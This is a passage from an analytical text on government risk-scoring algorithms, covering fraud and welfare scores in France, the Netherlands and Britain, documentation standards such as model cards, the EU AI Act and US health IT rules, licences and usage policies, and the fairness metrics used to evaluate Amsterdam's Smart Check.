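In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, including in the risk model. A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of people suspected of fraud. (A court had already stopped SyRI, another Dutch system for predicting fraud, in 2020.)

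The fines are far smaller than the cost of compensation. Each parent the government recognizes as a victim gets at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them. That is well above the early figure of 26,000, partly because the scheme also covers parents who suffered from the strict rules without being accused of fraud. Many parents were still waiting for a decision on losses above the basic €30,000, and the government did not expect to finish those cases in 2026.

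### France's family benefits score

The French score covers far more people than Rotterdam's, and its designers made better choices about data. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) runs France's family benefits, housing aid, minimum-income support and top-up for low-paid workers, and pays 13.8 million households. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026), which is challenging the score in court, counts more than 13 million scores a month, based on data about more than 32 million people.

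The French "fraud score" predicts a large and lasting overpayment, defined as at least €600 in total over at least six months, whether or not the household meant to deceive anyone. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports that the score prompted 166,000 checks in 2024. These were fewer than 1% of all the agency's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other agencies' data, but 46% of the checks that inspectors made in person. Only 7% of the checks prompted by the score led to a finding of fraud.

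In January 2026 CNAF replaced a model it had used since late 2019. It trained the new one on about 12,000 randomly selected files that it had checked in 2022 and 2023. In this sample, 18% of households had an overpayment of the kind the model predicts. CNAF does not update the model with the results of later checks, and plans to leave it unchanged for several years. Random selection and the exclusion of later checks both address the problem in Rotterdam, because past suspicion did not determine which households were in the training data. However, the model will become outdated as benefit rules change. The old one had relied on data from 2015 to 2017.

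Jonniaux (2026) reports in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* that the French job agency is also testing a score, which has 26 criteria and was trained on 60,000 checks of job-seekers, five times as many checks as CNAF used. If staff picked those job-seekers because they seemed suspicious, the larger number will not make the data better.

CNAF's model is a logistic regression, which is much easier to inspect than 500 trees. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

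p / (1 − p) = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each feature x multiplies the odds by a fixed number, e^b, called its odds ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it. Suppose a household has a 10% chance of a large overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. If it receives more than €250 a month of the top-up for low-paid workers, which has an odds ratio of 2.7, the odds rise to 0.3, or a probability of 23%. If it also has a child over 19 at home, which has an odds ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 31%.

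CNAF published the code and the ratios in January 2026. The final score combines two formulas, weighted by the number of months each covers in the previous two years. The first has 17 features and covers the months before March 2025, when most of France began to receive income declarations pre-filled by the state from employers' data. The second has 11 features and covers the months since then. By December 2026, the second formula therefore makes up about seven-eighths of the score in most of the country.

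| Household's situation | Odds ratio before pre-filled forms | Odds ratio since | CNAF's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €250 a month of top-up for low-paid work | 2.7 | 2.6 | Complicated forms every three months |
| More than €1,400 a month of benefits in total | 1.9 | 2.9 | Larger sums and several benefits that affect each other |
| More than €560 a month of minimum-income support | 1.8 | Not used | Income rules that are hard to follow |
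| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | The family may forget to report the child's earnings |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 | The family may forget to report a new job |
| Two or more unverified corrections that lower the pre-filled income by over €150 a month | – | 2.9 | – |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | Smaller benefits |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | Someone helps with the forms |

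Most of these features describe poor people whose circumstances are complicated. Households with no income have less to report incorrectly, so their risk is lower than that of people with small earnings that change from month to month. CNAF acknowledges that the score selects low-income households more often than better-off ones. It argues that the benefits most prone to error depend on income, so a useful model has to use features that reflect income.

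The row on guardians suggests that the same data could be used to offer people help. Households with a guardian to help them fill in the forms have less than a third of the odds of a large overpayment. Guardianship differs from ordinary help in other ways, so ordinary help may not work equally well for everyone. But the pre-filled forms also suggest that help is useful, and a year after they were introduced, Cnaf reported that people accept 96% of them without changes. When a family has a high score, the agency could offer help with its next declaration before a debt builds up. It already uses its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits, in particular the top-up for low-paid workers.

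The new penalty for corrections is more troubling. A mother whose employer reports her wages late may have to lower the figure on the form twice, and her odds then nearly triple unless a specialist unit has checked her corrections. Cnaf told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken, according to the minutes, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). But a claimant who knew about the rule might decide it was safer to leave a wrong figure uncorrected.

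Committee members also asked why the model targets only overpayments, when the same confusion about forms can leave a family with too little. CNAF replied that about 90% of underpayments are corrected within two years without a targeted check, but only 40% of overpayments. A check can still find money that the agency owes the family, and underpayments make up a quarter of the total amount corrected by all CNAF's checks.

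### What happens when sensitive features are deleted

The obvious remedy is to remove the features that should not count. CNAF did this more carefully than most agencies. It removed sex and address because nothing in the benefit rules could justify a link with overpayments. It also removed nationality, even though foreigners face special conditions. It left out records of earlier checks and of how often people phoned or logged in. It kept an age limit for children because several benefits stop at particular ages. It was willing to use disability benefits, but they did not improve the predictions enough to stay in the model.

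This rule is better than Rotterdam's approach, in which anything in the file could become a feature, because claimants can understand and challenge the reasons for using a feature. A claimant can see why having a grown-up child at home makes a mistake more likely, and can dispute the explanation if it is wrong. Nobody could give a similar explanation of why playing sports should matter. Deletion also guarantees that changing a person's nationality, with everything else the same, leaves the score unchanged, so the model would pass the reporters' two-copies test for nationality.

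It might not pass the other test, which compares real groups. In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians studied who was in the top 5% of scores. Their study is an exhibit in the court case, and La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief for the claimants, summarizes its results for the new model. Couples with at least one foreign partner, households with a member from outside the EU, single mothers, and families receiving an allowance for a disabled child were all over-represented in the top 5%. The model does not use any of these characteristics as a feature.

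The brief comes from one side in a lawsuit, and CNAF has disputed that the study is reliable or significant. But the study came from CNAF's own statistics department and covered everyone who received benefits in 2024, so sampling error can't explain the result. The mechanism is also familiar, since the care-management score disadvantaged Black patients without using race. If foreign couples more often have low and irregular earnings, a model that adds points for irregular earnings will select them more often. In Rotterdam, claimants who had not passed the language requirement also tended to have a caseworker's note that they would take a long time to find a job. If the city had deleted the language features, the model could still have picked up some of the same information from those notes.

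The best figures on what deletion achieved concern single parents and appear in Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). Single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the old model. Under the new model, they make up 43% with the first formula and 40% with the second, which is for pre-filled forms. Their share changed little despite an ethical review, a random training sample and a strict rule on features.

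Part of the reason is that single parents have large overpayments more often, in 31% of their files compared with 18% overall. They account for 27% of all large overpayments, which implies that they are around 16% of households. On these figures, they are about twice as likely as other households to have a large overpayment. But they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the old model, so they were about five times as likely as other households to be in that group. Inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1%.

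Ranking people by risk tends to exaggerate differences between groups, even if the model is accurate. The households with the most risk factors are at the top of the list, and a group with somewhat more risk factors on average can make up most of the top. As a result, an overpayment to a single mother is much more likely to be found than the same overpayment to a couple. Deleting one or two features does little to reduce this disparity, because it comes from the combination of the remaining features and from the decision to investigate the highest-ranked households first.

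The working group noted that inspectors could make the selection less concentrated by going further down the list. Checking the top 5% instead of the top 1% would lower the share of single parents from around 50% to between 40% and 43%. But this would hardly be an improvement for single parents as a group, because inspectors would check 690,000 households instead of 138,000, and the number of single parents among them would rise from about 69,000 to more than 275,000.

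Deleting a feature can widen the gap between groups, and nobody can predict this by reading a list of features. In the artificial data that the reporters built for Rotterdam, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, although being a woman raised a person's score. If the city had ignored sex, women's scores would have fallen relative to men's and the gap would have widened.

An agency that deletes a sensitive feature from its model should therefore keep the information separately for testing. Without any record of nationality, CNAF could not have discovered that foreign couples were over-represented. It now plans to track the checks inspectors carry out by sex, nationality, age, disability and several other characteristics. Keeping such records is itself risky, as the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality data showed, so the staff who choose whom to investigate should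 not have access to them.

CNAF and its opponents disagree mainly about what to do with the remaining gap. La Quadrature du Net argues that using a family's circumstances to calculate its benefit is quite different from using them to select it for a check, because only the second puts the family at a disadvantage. This seems right, and it weakens CNAF's argument that these features are unavoidable because the benefit rules use them too. CNAF argues more convincingly that its inspectors can visit only so many homes, and that random checks would find fewer overpayments while sending more inspectors to households with no income.

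CNAF also has other options. It could limit single parents' share of the checks to 27%, their share of large overpayments, though it would then recover somewhat less money per visit. It could also select some of each year's checks at random and use the results to train the next model. Amsterdam tried to remove such gaps by adjusting its welfare-fraud model, and eventually abandoned the model. Simplifying the forms has a better record than either adjustment or deletion, because it prevents the mistakes that inspectors would otherwise find.

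## Writing down the intended and forbidden uses

Rotterdam's handbook for data scientists left out the city's own bias check, and nobody ran the check. People who take over a score know only what their predecessors wrote down, including any limits on its use. An intended-use statement records what a model is for, who may use it, on whom, and which uses its owner forbids.

Many such statements, like the one in NarxCare's manual, are too general for anyone to break. A statement can restrain staff only if an outsider could compare it with what they did and tell whether they had broken it.

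### A statement for an overdose score

Suppose a county health service has a score predicting which patients will overdose on opioids. The table shows two ways to write each part of the statement of intended and forbidden uses.

| Element | Vague wording | Enforceable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To support safer opioid prescribing | To find patients likely to have an opioid overdose within six months, so that a nurse can offer them help |
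| Permitted actions | Clinicians should respond appropriately | Staff may offer naloxone, a check for dangerous drug combinations, or an appointment within a week |
| Users | Authorized healthcare professionals | Doctors and nurses who are treating the patient at one of the county's 12 clinics |
| Population | Patients receiving opioids | Adults with an opioid prescription in the past 90 days, except those in cancer or end-of-life care |
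| Forbidden uses | The score should not be the sole basis for a decision | Nobody may use the score to refuse, reduce or delay a prescription. The county gives no scores to pharmacies, insurers, employers or police unless the law compels it to |
| Evidence | Validated on real-world data | In 2025 the county tested the score on 60,000 of its own patients. Of every 100 patients flagged, 4 had an overdose within six months |
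| Owner | The analytics team | The county's medical director, who can switch the score off and must answer complaints within 14 days |
| Expiry date | Reviewed periodically | The software stops showing scores on 31 December 2027 unless the director has published a new test |

Rules often forbid using a score as the "sole basis" for a decision, but this is almost impossible to enforce, because a doctor who cuts a dose can nearly always name a second reason. Forbidding any use of the score to cut a dose is clearer, but a doctor could still use it and not mention it. The county therefore needs a record that doesn't depend on the doctor's honesty. Its software could log who opened each score, and a second doctor could review any dose cut within 30 days of the score being opened. If the score flags 1,200 patients a year and a tenth of them would have had a cut anyway, the second doctor has about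 120 extra cases to read, or two or three a week, which seems manageable for 12 clinics.

The evidence row also limits misuse. A pharmacist who knows that 96 of every 100 flagged patients will not overdose in the next six months has little justification for refusing all of them. The expiry date matters because prescribing habits and street drugs change, which can make an old score less accurate even though its numbers look as precise as before.

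### Model cards and datasheets

Developers have had a standard format for such statements since 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, who later reviewed Rotterdam's model, and several colleagues proposed the model card. This short document accompanies a model and describes its intended uses and users, its out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, and its performance for different groups of people. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, which records why and how the data were collected and any tasks they should not be used for.

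Datasheets matter because reusing a dataset can cause harm even if nobody has turned it into a score. Immigration officers wanted Medicaid's address records, for example, and the fraudsters among Epsilon's clients wanted lists of names. A charity could have attached a datasheet to its donor list that prohibited sale to sweepstakes companies. But model cards and datasheets began as voluntary practices, and people who ignore them face no penalty unless a contract or a law imposes one.

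### Instructions for use in the EU

The European Union's AI Act makes some of the information in a model card compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the developer (the "provider" in the act) to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose and accuracy, and explain how people should oversee it. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and cover the system's expected lifetime and maintenance. Where appropriate, they must report how well the system performs for particular groups.

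A separate article obliges deployers to follow the instructions, so a breach can have legal consequences. But the developer decides how to describe the purpose, and a description as broad as "to support decisions about benefits" rules out very few uses. The instructions are not the only source for the intended purpose, since the act's definition also includes what the developer says in sales material. Article 13 requires the developer to give the instructions to the deployer, but not to the people being scored.

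### The US rule on health software

The closest American equivalent is a federal requirement that is about to disappear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic record systems that US hospitals use. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label.

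Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes the attributes, which covered the tool's developer and funders, its intended purpose and patients, its training data, and any risks or limits the developer knew of. They also covered how the developer had validated the tool, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The rule also required developers to manage their tools' risks.

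In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove these duties in a new rule, HTI-5. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept its proposal for predictive tools. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes the source attributes, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both up to date.

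ONC's main argument in the proposal was that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the duties had improved patient care, for instance by getting rid of deficient algorithms (Healthcare Dive, 2025). That is true, but the duties had applied for less than a year, and a hospital that decides not to buy a tool after reading its label is unlikely to announce it.

ONC also found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some replied that the real readers are a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. This reply is persuasive because a purchasing team may read a card only once, before signing a contract that covers thousands of patients. How often doctors open the card is therefore a poor measure of its value.

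The strongest argument for removal is that other rules already address the same concerns. ONC pointed to the FDA and to a federal rule against discrimination. But Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Bamboo Health says of NarxCare. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a warning that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified record systems, which support more than 96% of US hospitals.

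Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require vendors to update them with every new version of a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic may have to take what the vendor offers.

Any such contract should state who paid for the tool and how the vendor earns its money. WISeR, a Medicare pilot, uses AI to help decide whether to refuse treatments in advance, and vendors receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84%. Payment may not explain the difference, but a hospital that knew how the vendor was paid would have had a reason to check the refusals.

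### What Britain discloses about a fraud score

British government departments have to publish a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published one for a model that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff review the riskiest requests before DWP pays.

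DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* has 51 fields, grouped here by subject.

| Part of the form | What DWP discloses | What DWP withholds or leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The responsible team and its head's job title; no outside company is involved | – |
| Purpose and benefits | To find risky requests before payment; the model is about three times as effective as random selection | How many flags turn out to be right |
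| Alternatives | DWP has other fraud controls, which it calls complementary | Any alternative it considered |
| Use by staff | A person makes every decision, without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case | How often DWP uses the model; "N/A" for training |
| Appeals | Claimants can appeal against a payment decision in the usual way | No separate process for the model |
| The model | It uses live claim data; DWP retrains it if performance drops or a fairness test finds disparities | The model's name, version and architecture, and its datasets |
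| Training data | Characteristics of past claims and the outcomes of past advances | Eight of nine fields, including quantity, completeness, collection and sharing |
| Live data | The Universal Credit system supplies it | Processing, storage and sharing |
| Impact and risks | "Minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment, with a link to a fairness analysis | Any specific risk; both fields contain the same assessment |

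DWP withholds 17 of the form's 51 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, an exemption that protects law enforcement. The withheld fields include the model's name, although the form has a title.

The disclosed fields are still useful because they confirm that the model exists, identify the team that runs it, and describe some safeguards in enough detail to test. DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with flagged ones so that staff can't assume every case is suspicious. It also says that a claimant who is refused an advance can ask again, and that the refusal does not automatically lead to the refusal of the whole benefit claim. A claimant whose benefit was refused automatically after a declined advance could quote that statement in an appeal.

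The performance figure doesn't show how often the model's flags are right. If 1% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, a model three times as effective is right in 3% of its flags, and 97% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the random rate is 10%, the model is right 30% of the time. DWP could work out the actual rate from the control group it used to calculate the ratio.

Claimants would be unable to detect most misuse. Suppose DWP started using the scores to decide whose other benefits to investigate. The form has no field for forbidden uses, so the new use would not contradict anything in it, and DWP withholds the fields on data sharing. Asking the member of staff who handled the request would not help either, because DWP doesn't tell staff which cases came from the model. This is a sensible protection against biased decisions, but it means that neither the claimant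 nor the member of staff knows why the request was held up. A delay would not show that the model had flagged the request, because flagged requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer than automatically approved ones, and DWP's other fraud checks cause similar delays.

DWP has a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. An advance is a quick payment to someone new to the system, and a fraudster who knew the model's features could invent a claim that it wouldn't flag. CNAF published its model's code and odds ratios, but disclosure is less risky for CNAF because its score mostly finds mistakes rather than fraud. The argument for secrecy applies to features and thresholds, but it is much weaker for the amount of training data and weaker still for the agreements under which DWP shares claimants' data with others.

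The campaign group Big Brother Watch argues in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that secrecy is growing. It says that the model scores around a million people a year, that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret, and that the department now withholds information it used to disclose. The group obtained internal documents on the model's fairness, which suggests that freedom of information requests can sometimes uncover details that the public form omits.

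### What studies of documentation measure

Researchers have mostly measured whether documents exist and how complete they are. The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

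About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards with a completed section on uses, 58% described what the model was for and only 8% mentioned misuse or uses outside its scope. A completed section doesn't necessarily mean the developer thought about the subject, since 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact appear to have been generated by the software that built the model.

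Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models but did not change significantly for the other 26, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Downloads measure a model's popularity, not how people use it. If better cards attract more users, they could also attract more people who misuse the model.

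In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) combined 15 guidelines into a list of 220 items that a model's documentation might report. Four reviewers checked the documents for 12 widely used clinical models from Epic, the health-records company. The median document reported 39% of the applicable items.

All 12 documents explained how staff should use the model in care and who should use it. At most one warned users when to stop using it, and none gave the uncertainty in its performance figures. A third of them did not report the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, which a doctor needs before acting on a flag. An intended purpose is evidently easy to write down, but the information someone would need to reject the model for a particular setting is often missing. Still, 220 items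 is too many for any one document, and some of the gaps do no harm.

Even a completed field can mislead. Epic's documents give each model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's models. For missed appointments, Epic reported 0.77, but the outside tests averaged 0.62. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the outside tests averaged 0.65. Epic's figures may have been correct for the hospitals where it tested the models. Results varied so much between hospitals that Patel and colleagues recommend local testing before use, which is why the invented county's statement cites its own patients.

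A more basic problem is that many systems never appear in public registers. The 70 government organizations that the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed in 2024 reported 433 AI systems, but only 5% of these were in the national algorithm register. Registration was not yet a general legal duty. Britain had already made its form compulsory for central departments when Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found 32 public bodies using AI, many of them in more than one way. These counts don't show whether agencies use registered systems more carefully than unregistered ones.

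Since July 2023, New York City employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants, or face penalties. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have one and think it exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and neither applicants nor researchers can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Official checks have not resolved the uncertainty. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies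 and found one problem, but the State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The New York result is a good argument against letting deployers judge whether a duty applies to them. A law could instead require every employer above a certain size to declare publicly whether it uses such a tool. An investigator could then prove that a declaration was false.

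None of these studies tests whether a written limit prevents misuse, though a test is feasible. The invented county could introduce its second-doctor reviews in six clinics chosen at random, leave the other six with the written ban alone, and compare how often flagged patients had their doses cut. It would also have to check on patients who left the clinics, because a clinic that sent a patient away would not record a dose cut.

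### Licences that forbid uses

Developers who publish a model for anyone to download can forbid certain uses in its licence. The best-known licences of this kind, the Responsible AI Licenses, let people use a model only if they follow a list of restrictions. The version for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, forbids exploiting a group's vulnerabilities based on its age or its physical or mental characteristics. It also forbids using the model in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, for example to predict that someone will commit fraud.

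These terms are much more specific than most model cards, but they can block helpful uses too. BLOOM's licence also forbids giving medical advice and interpreting medical results, both of which could be useful in a clinic. Because the same model can help or harm people, restricting an action, such as refusing treatment, is more suitable than restricting a whole field.

Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted around 40,000 repositories of models and software that had adopted licences forbidding certain uses by the end of 2023. The count doesn't show whether users comply. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, where the developer can't see it. To enforce the licence, the developer has to learn of a breach and be willing to sue. A person harmed by a forbidden score is usually not a party to the licence and may have no right to enforce it.

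### Usage policies and what companies enforce

AI companies that run models on their own servers can see how customers use the models and can close accounts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid social scoring, profiling people by their behaviour or personal traits, and using only a profile to predict that someone will commit a crime. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including housing, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 has a similar rule about human supervision that explicitly covers social welfare.

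The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. It also requires a qualified person to review the model's output in fields such as healthcare and insurance, but Anthropic says this applies when the output goes to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. An insurer that buys a score from a vendor for internal use may therefore fall outside the rule.

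Requiring human review is a modest limit. DWP's advances model would satisfy it, since a person makes every decision, and so would NarxCare.

The companies' own misuse reports show that they enforce some of these rules. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account whose user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to flag members of a persecuted minority. In August 2025 Anthropic described a user who had fed stolen computer records to its model Claude to build profiles of the victims from their online behaviour.

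These are real cases of people trying to profile others to harm them, and the companies stopped providing the service. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many they missed. A ban only blocks access to one company's model, so the author of the Uyghur proposal could have finished it with another. Both cases also looked suspicious, unlike a licensed insurer's request for help predicting which patients will be expensive.

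AI companies' usage policies also don't apply to most of the scores that affect vulnerable people. Rotterdam's decision trees and CNAF's regression are small models that run on an agency's own computers, so no outside AI company can cut them off. If a developer used an AI company's model to write the code for such a score, the company could see a request for an ordinary statistical program, but not the letters the agency later sends to the people with the highest scores.

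## Testing for error and unfairness before launch

An agency that runs its own small model has to find the model's faults itself, preferably before they cause anyone to lose a payment. Amsterdam tried harder than most when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and it let outsiders examine the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that such independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are comparatively rare. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the reporters therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

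### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam caseworkers check each new welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

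Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, find a problem in a larger share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and get better results than its staff. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. But a high score still led to an investigation, so the use was punitive despite that aim.

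The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and produces a score largely by adding the values from those curves. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's savings raised the score, which is much harder with a model like Rotterdam's. The city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

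An explainable model can still learn from bad labels. The label here was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

The training data also contained too many positive cases, as Rotterdam's had. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, but staff flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process, according to Lighthouse Reports. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were positive, 7% of ordinary applications really need investigation, and the features are related to mistakes in the same way in both. The odds of a positive case would be 1 to 1 in the training data and 7 to 93 in real life, so every score would overstate the odds by a factor of about 13. The threshold score of 0.56 would suggest a 56% chance that something is wrong, but the real chance would be about 9%.

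### One model, several verdicts

The city gave the reporters test results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which can be used to reconstruct the outcomes for 1,000 people in each group. For example, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of those who needed no investigation. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the other 59.7% did.

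| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Needed investigation but not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Rightly left alone | 226 | 393 |

These counts produce four different comparisons of the same model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group treated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
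| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones. Yet its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. The first comparison could be used to argue that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the second that it was, if anything, too lenient with them. The fairness tree that Saleiro and colleagues developed does not settle this, because for punitive uses it leads to either the false positive rate (the first comparison) or the false discovery rate (the second).

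The city chose the third measure, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It argued that the false discovery rate is mostly about efficiency, while this share shows how the burden of needless investigations falls on each group. The choice is reasonable, but it can hide unequal false positive rates. The city would count the model as fair if it wrongly flagged 15% of each group. In these data, however, only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. The false positive rate would therefore be 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants, so among people who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants would still be more likely to be flagged.

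### Why the measures conflict

Building the model more carefully could not have removed this conflict. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equation that links the measures for any score with a threshold. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and FDR its false discovery rate.

In a group of N people, the predicted outcome is true for pN. The model flags all of them except those it misses, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is not true gives the false positive rate:

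FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Suppose Amsterdam had made both groups' false discovery rates 36% and their false negative rates 50%. The last two terms would then be the same for both groups, but the first would be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones, so their false positive rates would have to be 42% and 25%. All three rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

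Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the ratings were equally reliable and the false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

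The choice of which measure to equalize doesn't follow from the equation, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The equation also assumes that the recorded base rates are correct, which is risky when the labels are subjective. Suppose that a tenth of the 354 "right" flags on non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's figures were caseworkers' misjudgements, and that the labels for Dutch applicants were all correct. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33% to 40%, and they would no longer do better than Dutch applicants on the only measure that had favoured them. A tester should therefore have two investigators independently judge a sample of the same files, without seeing the applicant's name or nationality, before relying on any of these rates.

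### Reweighting the training data

In 2022 the city tried the first model on recent applications. Experts then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model, the caseworkers tended to wrongly flag Dutch people and women more often.

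To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, which makes some records count for more during training without changing their contents. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants have a positive label. The textbook version of the method gives each positive non-Western case a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each negative one 50/40, or 1.25. For Western cases, the positive ones get 1.25 and the negative ones 0.83. Positive cases then make up half of each group's total weight, so features that separate the groups are less useful for predicting the label. Nationality is still not an input to the model.

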